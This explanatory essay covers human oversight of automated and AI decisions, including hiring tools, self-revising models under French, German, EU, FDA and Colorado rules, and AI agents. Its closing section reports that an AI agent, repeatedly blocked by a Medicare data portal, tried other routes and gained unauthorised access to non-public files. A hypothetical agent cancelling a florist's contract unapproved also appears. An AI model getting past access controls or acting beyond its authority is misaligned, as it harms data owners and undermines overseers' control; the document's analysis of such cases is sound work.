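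The same assessment suggests that few UK businesses report automated decision-making because many systems keep some human involvement. A more worrying possible explanation is the mislabelling described in the recruitment report. The ICO published both documents in March 2026. The recruitment report is the better guide on this point because ICO staff looked at how employers used the tools.

### Tracking and tracing

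This leaves open how much influence a person needs to be in control. The best-known philosophical answer is in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing what it meant. The two philosophers observed that being "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control anything.

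They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control their actions if the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. For an automated system, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
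- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that "system" here includes the people and organisation around the software. Tracing requires at least one person who can both understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it, so naming someone on a form is not enough.

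Tracking is a matter of degree. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, it depends more on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on how directly they operate it. Suppose the employer thinks career gaps are irrelevant, and two applicants differ only in that one took three years off. The tool scores that applicant 54 and the other 62. If the recruiter reads both applications and treats them alike, the tool and recruiter together still track the employer's reasons, though the tool alone does not. If the recruiter follows the scores, tracking fails. It also fails for an applicant whose score drops from 45 to 37 because of a career gap, however good the recruiter is, because the tool rejects that applicant before the recruiter sees the application.

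Tracing can fail even when conscientious people work at every stage. The recruiter may accept responsibility for the shortlist but not know that the tool changes every month. An engineer at the developer may understand the retraining but regard hiring as the employer's business. Neither meets both parts of the condition. The employer could fix this by training a manager to understand the updates and giving that manager the power to stop them. On a reasonable reading, the manager need not have predicted the career-gap penalty, only to know that retraining can have such effects and to look for them. How much understanding is enough remains open. Kozlovski says the theory is deliberately vague about this so that it can suit different kinds of system.

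The theory and the law can lead to different conclusions about the same process. Unlike the ICO, the philosophers count the system's designers among the people who can exercise control, so a well-monitored tool could be under meaningful human control even if nobody reviews individual applications. A recruiter might also satisfy the legal criteria while the tool and recruiter together fail to track the employer's reasons. The legal test protects an applicant's interest in having a person consider the case. The philosophical theory doesn't guarantee this, but it better explains why a process involving many people can produce a result that none of them wanted.

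Kozlovski raises the difficulty that reasons sometimes don't determine a single best choice. One applicant may have more experience and another more imagination, with no fact about which matters more. A system can't track an answer that doesn't exist, so tracking can't be used to judge whether it was right to rank one above the other. Wilson and colleagues created choices of this sort by making the candidates equally qualified, and the AI's preferences determined the ranking. One such choice may be harmless, but if the tool settles hundreds of them in favour of the same kind of person, the overall pattern can violate the employer's clear reason to avoid discrimination. The employer should therefore check tracking across groups of decisions as well as in individual ones.

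### Monitoring, choosing and working together

Tracking and tracing are hard to check from a description of a process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) starts with the more concrete question of what a person's answer can change. Its model uses the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can calculate in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and use the answer to continue. In the model, the program is the automated part of the process and the person is the oracle.

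A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different possible outputs. If every answer leads to the same place, asking was pointless. The researchers use this to define three human roles:

| Role | Real queries | What the person can do | A route planner would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the process run or stop it | Offer one route to accept or reject |
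| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Supply the final output | Offer several routes to choose from |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Shape the result as it develops | Discuss times, stops and preferences along the way |

In mathematical terms, an endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine queries the oracle once and returns the oracle's answer. An involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can query the oracle repeatedly and keep calculating between queries.

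The mathematics doesn't capture some practical differences that matter to people. The researchers point out that a route planner could show a driver either 20 yes-or-no questions or one long list of every combination of answers. Both give the driver the same options, but the list would have more than a million (2²⁰) entries.

In the hiring example, no human takes part in the 600 automatic rejections. The recruiter's choice of 50 from 400 is an endpoint action. If the recruiter could only approve or cancel the tool's shortlist, the role would be only trivial monitoring. It would become an involved interaction if the tool prompted the recruiter to say what to value, proposed a ranking, and revised it in response to the recruiter's objections. Requiring the tool to display the question "Should a three-year career gap count against this applicant?" would have revealed the new penalty immediately.

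Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question exposes part of the machine's reasoning and gives the person a chance to change it. They argue that data protection law and the EU's AI Act concentrate on people who step in near the end and may face an output they can't examine.

However, involved interaction makes it harder to trace the cause of a bad result. When a person makes a single choice at the end, their contribution is fairly easy to see. After 30 exchanges, a bad result might come from their fourth answer, the machine's response to the ninth, or the combination. The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable, since the steps that make a process easier to explain also make it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

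They are probably right about individual cases, but "unavoidable" is too strong for a process that runs thousands of times. An employer could replay recorded sessions with one answer changed, or compare recruiters who get different questions, to estimate what each part contributes. This could show that a certain question nearly always decides the result, which would help assign responsibility, though it wouldn't prove what caused a particular rejection.

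A bigger weakness is that the model describes what a person could change, whether or not they ever do. A recruiter who always invites the 50 highest scorers still has an endpoint action, because a different answer from the recruiter would have produced a different shortlist. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this problem when they describe SCHUFA as an endpoint action that reverted to trivial monitoring because lenders relied on the score. The model can therefore rule out meaningful control when there are no real queries, but confirming that control is meaningful takes evidence about behaviour.

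### The reviewer as scapegoat

The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish called a person with formal authority but little influence a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Chiodo and colleagues explain the term, when something goes wrong, the human absorbs the accountability and the faulty system survives.

Chiodo and colleagues' main example is an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and was supposed to intervene if the car made a mistake. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing the employee to do anything. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, partly because its programmers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a designated place. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which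 is about the time a person takes to react. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal liability fell on the employee and not on the company.

The employee was partly to blame. She had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian before the alarm. But Uber had designed a job that required a person to stay alert while doing nothing, and inattention is a predictable result. Blaming only the employee gave the company less reason to change the job.

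The same could happen to a recruiter. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who excludes an applicant named April because an accredited system recommended it. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses in which Herbert might be responsible. He may be accountable, meaning he deserves blame. He may be answerable, meaning he is the one who should explain the decision. Or the decision may be attributable to him, meaning it reflects his own values. All three fit poorly when a recruiter unknowingly passes on the career-gap penalty, because the recruiter had no particular reason to suspect the tool, can't explain the low scores, and may believe that gaps don't matter.

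Nominal reviewers can still deserve some blame. A recruiter who had time to read the applications and chose not to has done something wrong. If a faulty system always excused its reviewers, they would have less reason to look for faults. Blame should depend on whether the reviewer had a fair chance to notice the problem and prevent it. Many reviewers will not have had that chance, and responsibility should then move to whoever set the workload, bought the tool or withheld the information.

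### Regulating the whole process, or grading it

Governments have often responded to worries about automation by adding a person to oversee the algorithm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed such policies. They expected reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm, but none defined "meaningful" involvement precisely. Green proposed shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. The later experiments described above support that shift, because people in them failed to exercise the independent judgement the policies assumed.

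In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite Green's survey, which includes more than 40 US government policies that require human involvement or oversight. They think regulators keep falling into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators in this trap assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. It can just as easily combine a person's slowness and bias with a machine's inflexibility.

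The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the problem. Boeing expected an automated system to handle routine adjustments to the stabiliser and pilots to handle anything unusual. But the system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the pilots had neither the training nor the information to overrule it reliably. That mismatch contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and machine as a single system, as regulators already do to some extent with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A regulator would first decide the person's role, which might be to correct errors, protect the applicant's dignity, justify the decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down. These roles need different conditions. A recruiter who is meant to correct errors needs time, information about the tool's weaknesses and feedback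 on past choices. Someone who phones rejected applicants and listens to them may do valuable work without making any decision more accurate.

This reply deals with the scapegoat problem better than a ban on nominal reviewers would, because it has the regulator examine how the job is designed. But close inspection would be expensive. A regulator can closely inspect a few reactor designs, but thousands of employers use hiring tools, each with its own workload, training and settings. For most of them, regulators would probably have to rely on standard tests and published results.

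Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would replace the two-way split between human and automated decisions with a scale that gives AI less authority as risk rises. AI could act alone on low-risk routine work such as data entry. For moderate risks it could propose decisions under mandatory human supervision, and for high risks it could only support a person who makes the final choice. Canada's directive on federal systems works similarly.

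With a scale, a slight change in the reviewer's role doesn't make the difference between no special duties and all of them. But Liu and Xu's scale grades the authority that people have on paper, and it relies on those people most when the stakes are highest. If a recruiter copies the tool's ranking, raising the job's risk level and requiring the recruiter to make the final choice won't help. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment wanted more practical support, including guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

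A better scale would therefore include how well people perform. An employer could add fictitious applications with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiter's pile and count how many the recruiter catches. A recruiter who catches eight out of ten has a much stronger claim to control than one who catches one, even if their job descriptions are identical. The test would cost little and harm no real applicant. But the employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If nobody has thought of errors involving career gaps, even a recruiter who catches eight out of ten planted errors might miss them.

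## Systems that change after a human has approved them

A recruiter who catches eight out of ten planted errors has shown that they can supervise one version of the hiring tool. When the tool is retrained the next month, the recruiter may do worse with the new version.

A person who approves a rule faces the same problem. The ICO treats the payment-card results as the business's own decision, but that assumes the rule stays as the business left it. If a system has since revised its own rule, the results are much less clearly the decisions of whoever approved the original.

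### What the person approved

Suppose a manager approves a scoring rule, R, in January. In February, retraining replaces it with a new rule, R′, which the manager never sees. The manager did approve the training method, L, which turns the current rule and some new data, D, into the next rule:

R′ = L(R, D)

Nobody could have worked out R′ in January, however carefully they studied L, because D did not exist yet. That is an important change, even though L is also a rule and the manager chose it. The payment-card results, by contrast, are attributable to the business because it could have predicted every one of them.

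The revision may matter to only a few applicants. In the hiring example, suppose the third retraining takes eight points off anyone with a career gap and leaves all other scores alone. The cut-off is 40, so the retraining changes the outcome only for people with gaps who would have scored between 40 and 47. If 30 of the 1,000 applicants are in that group, the new version rejects 600 people, where the previous one would have rejected 570. The manager's approval of the previous version explains only 570 of the 600 rejections.

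### The French answer

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, gave the strictest answer in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*. Senators had challenged a bill that adapted French data protection law to the GDPR and let public bodies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. They argued that a body using a self-learning algorithm would not know which rules it had applied and would be handing its rule-making power to software. They also argued that nobody could determine the rules in advance, so nobody could publish them in advance either.

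The court upheld this part of the bill, partly because it read the bill narrowly. The algorithm may only apply rules and criteria that the body responsible for the processing has defined beforehand. That body must disclose in each decision that it is based on an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents that explanation, the body can't rely on the algorithm alone. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as health data.

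The court held that a controller must have enough command of the processing "and its changes" to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing treated their case. It concluded that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on "algorithmes susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent" (algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply) if they do so "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement" (without the controller's control and validation).

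On this view, the original approval doesn't cover a revised rule, and the controller has to approve the new one. The ban depends on what the algorithm can do, regardless of whether anyone intended or could have foreseen a particular revision, or whether the revision did any harm.

It is less clear which algorithms the ban covers. It may cover only those that keep rewriting their rules in use, in which case a controller can comply by validating each revision, or it may cover most machine learning. The bill's history gives some support to the broader reading. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed the duty to explain in almost the words the court later quoted. Its stated aim was to stop automatic decisions by algorithms, such as deep learning, that the administration no longer controls and can't explain. The government also told the court that the bill allowed only algorithms that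 follow operations programmed by their designer.

The narrow reading fits the court's sentence better, since the words about validation would be pointless if no learning algorithm could qualify. The broad reading would also be odd, because it would exclude a small learned model but could allow a system with thousands of handwritten rules, which can be harder to explain. Under the narrow reading, a public body could freeze a model that nobody understands and truthfully say that it never revises itself. But the body would still have to explain each result in detail, which it probably couldn't do.

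The ban applies to public bodies, not private firms, and only when the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision. It does not cover an official who gives real consideration to a learning system's score, even if the score strongly influences the decision. The ruling remains a reference point in France, and the Conseil constitutionnel listed it among its case law on algorithms in the file for a 2023 case.

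### Germany limits the question

German law limits which administrative decisions can be fully automated. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the removal of an illegal building. It has a margin of assessment when it must apply a broad standard, such as suitability for a post, and the courts largely defer to its judgement.

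Ludwigs and Velling, in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, date the section to 1 January 2017. The Act of 1976 had already allowed authorities to issue administrative acts "with the help of" automatic devices, so German law also distinguishes between assisting an official and replacing one. The 2017 reform confirmed that an authority's duty to investigate the facts applies to automated procedures too.

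The broadcasting fee is the sort of case section 35a was written for, because it is a fixed amount that a household either owes or doesn't. A specific provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcasters fully automate their fee notices, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

Section 35a doesn't mention learning systems, but they have little use under it. Where the law allows only one correct result, a revised rule that gives a different result is wrong, and the authority can check any version against the statute. A German authority hiring civil servants couldn't automate the 600 rejections at all, because it has to judge suitability, so the question about the third retraining wouldn't arise.

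That makes section 35a safer than the French rule in one respect, since nobody has to understand a changing model. It is also cruder, because it rules out a fixed, well-tested scoring system wherever the law calls for judgement, even if officials judge worse than the system does. When the facts are uncertain, it also gives less protection than it seems to. The amount of the broadcasting fee involves no judgement, but a program that learns to infer from scattered records who lives at an address could still get worse after an update.

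Austria has been stricter than either country. A 2026 draft law published by the Austrian Parliament describes the current law as requiring a human to approve each written decision, and would allow these decisions to be fully automated. The draft may since have become law, so the Austrian position needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Approving a range of change in advance

A person can also approve a range of future rules instead of a single rule. The manager might approve monthly retraining on the condition that each new version passes certain tests before it goes live. The manager still can't predict R′, but can predict some of its properties.

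The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The word "may" means that a system that never changes can also fit the definition. The Act allows high-risk systems to learn in use, but if a change is a "substantial modification", the system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

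A change after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) excludes changes to the system "and its performance" that the developer determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

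A developer might hope to satisfy Article 43(4) by writing "we retrain the model every month". I don't think that would be enough. The article covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system, so the documentation should also set out how far the outputs may move. But the developers of recruitment tools generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and a vague plan could easily go unchallenged. (Developers should check these provisions against the amended text of the Act.)

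In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to authorise "predetermined change control plans", which set out the changes a company intends to make to a medical device later. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans, for example, might want to retrain it on images from new scanners. In its guidance, the FDA asks the company to describe the planned changes, explain how it will collect data and how it will test and release each new version, and assess the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

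These plans would be harder to write for hiring software. The company can check its stroke software's answer against the patient's eventual diagnosis, whether or not the software reported a stroke. An employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job, so it can identify the bad hires its software recommended but not the good candidates its software wrongly rejected.

### Colorado requires notice

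Colorado's new law doesn't require anyone to approve a revision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, a developer must instead tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. It must also tell them about two kinds of change that the Act defines:

- A **material update** is a new version, patch or other revision that the developer knows or reasonably should know is likely to materially affect the system's stated intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. The definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings. It excludes routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect.
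- An **intentional and substantial modification** is a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for, judged by its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use.

Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The developer must keep version identifiers and a change log for at least three years. A person who has been turned down can ask for the version number of the system involved, if it has one.

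The rules on change differ in how much they depend on what somebody planned or knew.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does anyone's intention or knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| French decision | An algorithm that can revise its rules without the controller's validation | No. |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | Yes, what the developer foresaw or planned at the original assessment. |
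| FDA plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Only as far as the company wrote its intentions into the plan. |
| Colorado, material update | A revision likely to affect outputs, performance or stated use | Yes, what the developer knew or reasonably should have known. |
| Colorado, intentional and substantial modification | A deliberate change that alters the system's use | Yes. The change must be deliberate, but its effect on the system's use need not be. |

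Lack of foresight has opposite effects in the EU and Colorado. Under the AI Act, a change that the developer failed to foresee is more likely to trigger a new assessment. In Colorado, a developer that could not reasonably have known an update would matter doesn't have to report it as material. The European rule gives developers a better reason to investigate what their updates might do. Colorado's "reasonably should know" standard makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance, but an applicant or regulator may have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have tested.

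### The third retraining

The French rule doesn't bind a private employer. If it did, it would bar the employer from using the tool as the sole basis for any of the 600 rejections, because the employer let each new version go live without looking at it. That includes the 570 rejections that the previous version would also have produced. The same would apply to rejections from before the first retraining if the tool could already revise itself without validation.

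The employer might reply that the tool doesn't revise *itself*, because an engineer at the developer starts the retraining each month. That could put it outside the literal wording of the ban. But the effect on applicants would be the same, and the employer would still lack command of the tool's "changes", which the French court required separately.

Suppose a manager at the employer does validate each version. The overall rejection rate has gone from 57% to 60%, which could easily be chance if the manager is comparing two months with different applicants. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants have career gaps, the rate among them has gone from 57% to 72%, which is much less likely to be chance. But the manager would have to think of checking those applicants separately.

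A better check, which doesn't depend on guessing right, is to run the same 1,000 applications through the old and new versions and have somebody read the 30 whose results differ. All 30 have a career gap, and a careful reader would probably notice by the tenth. If the manager notices and approves the new version anyway, the penalty becomes the employer's own rule. If the manager signs without reading, the employer has only replaced a nominal reviewer with a nominal validator, and the French decision doesn't specify how thorough a validation must be.

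Approving a range in advance has a similar weakness, because the limits may not cover what goes wrong. Suppose the employer's only limit concerns sex discrimination. Half of the applicants are women, 140 women and 60 men have career gaps, and the penalty keeps 21 of those women and nine of those men out of the next round. If the old version passed 215 of each sex, the new one passes 194 women and 206 men. The women's pass rate is 94% of the men's, above the 80% long used in the US as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, so the new version stays within the limit and the penalty goes live.

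A limit on the total amount of change would work better. If the employer had required a human to review any update that altered more than 1% of results, the third retraining would have exceeded that limit three times over, even though nobody had thought about career gaps. Each update should be compared with the version a human last reviewed, not with the previous month's. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates that each alter 0.9% of results could change the outcome for nearly 11% of applicants in a year without any human review.

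Small changes can also compound. If the recruiter invites fewer people with career gaps because their scores have fallen, next month's training data will contain fewer successful applicants with gaps, and the penalty may grow. If a high-risk system keeps learning, the AI Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into it.

Whether the third retraining is a substantial modification under the AI Act depends on the developer's documentation. If the developer planned for monthly retraining but never said how far scores might move, there is a good argument that it had not determined this change in advance. The retraining would then be a substantial modification if the penalty also affected the system's compliance with the Act, for example with its requirements on bias in training data.

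In Colorado, the retraining is probably a material update, because a developer that had compared the two versions would have known that results were changing. It isn't an intentional and substantial modification, since the tool still does the same job. The employer would therefore get a notice, but perhaps only after the tool had rejected people, and it might learn little more from the notice than that the developer had retrained the model. The version number could be more useful, because rejected applicants who compared theirs might discover that the same version had scored them all.

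### A model that never changes

Now suppose the developer never retrains the tool. From the start, the model has taken off one point for every three months an applicant has been out of work. No applicant in the training data had been out of work for more than a year, so the largest penalty was four points and nobody noticed it.

The employer then launches a campaign to attract parents returning to work, and many of the new applicants have been away for five years. Each of them loses 20 points. Someone who would have scored 59 without the gap scores 39, and the tool rejects them. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

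None of the rules on change covers this. The algorithm has not revised anything, so on the narrow reading of the French decision there is nothing to validate. There has been no modification under the AI Act and no update for the developer to report in Colorado. Other duties might help. The French duty to explain would apply to a public body. The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems in use, and deployers to make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But a manager who approved the tool in January and knows that nobody has changed it since could easily believe that the approval still holds.

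The advantage of a fixed system is therefore that it can be tested in advance, not that it is more predictable than an adaptive one. Before the campaign, the employer could have made up a few applications from people with five-year gaps and looked at the scores. It can't do this with next month's version of a learning tool, because that version doesn't exist yet. The rejected parents have a stronger complaint against this employer than the 30 applicants would have had against one that could not have tested the new version before it went live.

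The employer can also limit its approval to certain kinds of applicant. If nobody has tested the tool on career gaps of more than a year, the employer could send those applications straight to a recruiter. Recruiters would then handle the returning parents' applications, whether or not the tool learns after approval.

### Does validation defeat the point of learning?

The obvious objection to the French rule is that people use learning systems so that they don't have to approve every adjustment. A frozen model may also be less accurate than one that keeps learning, so a rule that discourages updates could leave people with worse decisions. The returning parents are an example. A tool that learned from a few successful returners might have reduced its own penalty, whereas the fixed tool will go on rejecting them. (It could only learn this if the employer hired some of them, which is unlikely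 while the tool rejects them automatically.)

The objection is stronger when a system needs to change quickly. A bank's fraud detector faces criminals who change their methods within hours, and waiting a month for approval might make it nearly useless. But it takes months to find out whether a new employee is any good, so a hiring tool that updates itself after every application learns little that it couldn't learn from a monthly batch.

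Validating a monthly batch takes little time. Reading the 30 changed results, at five minutes each, takes two and a half hours. A real retraining would probably change many more scores, in both directions, and the manager might have to read a sample instead. Suppose validation also delays each new version by two weeks, and each version is one percentage point more accurate than the last. The employer would then use the older version for half the month's applications and make about five extra mistakes per 1,000. Those mistakes matter, but they are fewer than the 30 rejections that a single unexamined update caused.

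The objection is much stronger against a rule that treats a tiny adjustment and a new model alike. An employer that must approve every change will soon approve changes without reading them. The employer would do better to let small changes through automatically and have a person validate any that exceed a limit set in advance. This would combine the French rule with the idea behind the FDA's plans. The French court's wording might allow it, because a controller that sets the limit, tests every version against it and can block a release arguably controls and validates the revisions. But a court could also insist that a person look at each revision.

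For the fraud detector, even a limit may not be enough, because the bank might need a large change within the hour. The bank could let the new version hold suspicious payments at once, since a customer can usually recover from a payment that arrives a day late. A person would still have to approve that version before the bank closed anyone's account.

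## AI agents that choose their own steps

A bank can require a person's approval before its fraud detector closes an account, because the bank knows in advance that closing the account is the step that matters. An AI agent's steps aren't listed in advance. A user gives one instruction, and the agent makes perhaps hundreds of choices in carrying it out, most of which no person sees. The legal tests for AI-made and AI-informed decisions are mostly written for one decision about one person, and it is often unclear which of an agent's choices would count as that decision.

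Agents take on what the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls open-ended tasks, with limited human direction, so a user may not foresee even the kind of thing an agent will do. A hiring tool that scores job applicants has a narrower task, and everybody knows it will reject people, even though nobody can say beforehand exactly whom.

### The florist's contract

Suppose a hotel group's purchasing manager tells an agent to cut supply costs by 5% this quarter, and gives it access to the group's contracts, invoices and email. Overnight, the agent takes 300 steps, including reading contracts, asking for quotes and scoring each supplier for value. At 3am it emails a florist 30 days' notice to end her contract, saving the hotels £9,000 a year. The florist is a sole trader who earns 60% of her income from the hotels. Nobody had told the agent that the hotels need flowers delivered on Sundays, when they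 host most of their weddings. The manager would never have dropped her, because no other local florist delivers on that day.

On one view, the manager decided to cancel the contract and the agent was only a tool. This tool view is simple, and it stops the hotels from disowning the result. It also works well when the instruction almost determines the outcome. If the manager had told the agent to cancel every contract whose price had risen by more than 10% in a year, the agent would have been applying the manager's rule, as in the ICO's payment-card example.

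"Cut costs by 5%" is not that sort of rule. The agent could have renegotiated prices, ordered less or switched suppliers, and the manager could not have worked out that the florist would lose her contract. The instruction also came too early to count as meaningful involvement, just as designing a system does in the ICO's view. The tool view is really an answer to who is responsible, and the hotel group can be responsible without the manager having decided anything. (Contract law has its own way of settling whether the notice binds the hotels.)

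A second answer is to treat each step as a separate AI-made decision. This gives the right result in the florist's case, because the cancellation was a decision about her, no person took part in it, and losing 60% of her income is surely a significant effect, so the UK safeguards for solely automated decisions would apply. A limited company in her place would not get them, because data protection law protects only individuals.

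But what counts as a step depends on how the developer built the software. One developer's agent might do the job in 300 small steps and another's in 40 large ones, with the same result for the florist. Most steps, such as opening an invoice, affect nobody, and the step that does the damage can look harmless. Perhaps at step 41 the agent labelled flowers "non-essential", and at step 187 it left Sunday delivery out of its comparison because the rival quotes didn't mention it. By then the cancellation was close to inevitable, but anyone reviewing either step alone would probably have approved it.

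On the third answer, a human decides only at points of approval, and everything in between is preparation. Offices already work this way when junior staff do a great deal unsupervised and bring the letter to a manager to sign. If the agent had drafted the notice and the manager had considered it before pressing "send", the cancellation would have been an AI-informed decision.

This approval view depends largely on what the manager sees. A request that reads "Florist, 18% above market price, non-essential, saves £9,000" would not mention Sundays either. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a manager who can only approve or refuse it is doing trivial monitoring. The view also leaves a loophole, because if everything between approvals is mere preparation, the hotels could avoid making any automated decisions by having very few approval points.

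A combination of the step-by-step and approval views works better than either. The law should treat each outcome for a person, rather than each step, as a decision, and classify it by whether someone properly considered it before it took effect. If the agent also halved its orders from two other sole traders, there would be three decisions to classify that night, no matter how many steps the agent took. The label at step 41 would not be a decision, but the hotels would need to know about it to explain the cancellation to the florist. Counting outcomes still misses harm that builds up slowly, as when an agent cuts a supplier's orders by 1% every week and no single cut is significant.

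### What regulators have published

Inside Privacy raises the question of whether legal frameworks designed mostly for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that operate so independently. Official publications on agents have so far concentrated instead on the organisation using an agent, which stays responsible for it.

The UK's ICO published a report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026, which it did not intend as guidance. Organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, according to SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*. The ICO also expects agents to increase automated decision-making, and it sees difficulty in working out who is the controller (who decides why and how to use personal data) and who is a processor (who handles the data on the controller's behalf). This gets harder if an agent picks outside services itself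 mid-task.

The ICO's concern about purpose is its most useful one for limiting an agent's authority. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal data than they need. A purpose such as "cutting costs" could be used to justify reading almost anything, including the florist's emails about an illness. "Comparing suppliers' prices and delivery terms" is narrower, and the hotels can enforce it by not giving the agent access to email.

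The compliance software company NAVEX (2026) explains that organisations whose agents make automated decisions need to consider how people can contest those decisions and how a human can effectively intervene. Both are hard without records. If the hotels have kept only the final email, nobody can tell the florist why she lost the contract, and a manager asked to reconsider the decision has no other record to examine.

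In May 2026 the ICO announced that its work for 2026/27 would include dedicated guidance on agentic AI, so it's worth checking whether it is out before relying on the January report. TechRound (2026) reports that in March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued compliance guidance for traders that deploy AI agents, and that a joint forum of four UK regulators published a paper on how agents affect data protection, cybersecurity and competition.

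Singapore has gone further than the ICO and written a framework specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sets out its four parts:

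- assessing and bounding the risks upfront
- making humans meaningfully accountable
- implementing technical controls and processes
- enabling end users to take responsibility.

Limiting risks in advance suits agents particularly well. The hotels can't predict the agent's 300 steps, but they can restrict what any step can do. They might cap each order at £500 and prevent the agent from sending cancellation notices. The agent could still mistakenly label flowers "non-essential", but it could only recommend cancelling them.

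Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The authority updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so summaries from January may be out of date.

Neither the ICO's report nor Singapore's framework creates a legal duty to stop an agent for approval or to log its steps, so any such duty has to come from other law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but its list of high-risk uses does not include purchasing.

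### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, got into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent was supposed to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

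Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that on 18 June (19 June in Australia) the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes and gained unauthorised access. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The portal holds statistics on matters such as spending, and Albanese had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information.

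An agent got into the Medicare portal in June, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed at the time. In July, OpenAI's models also accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, responded on 24 July with a public notice about the opportunities and risks of agents. It did not hear about the Medicare incident until 15 September.

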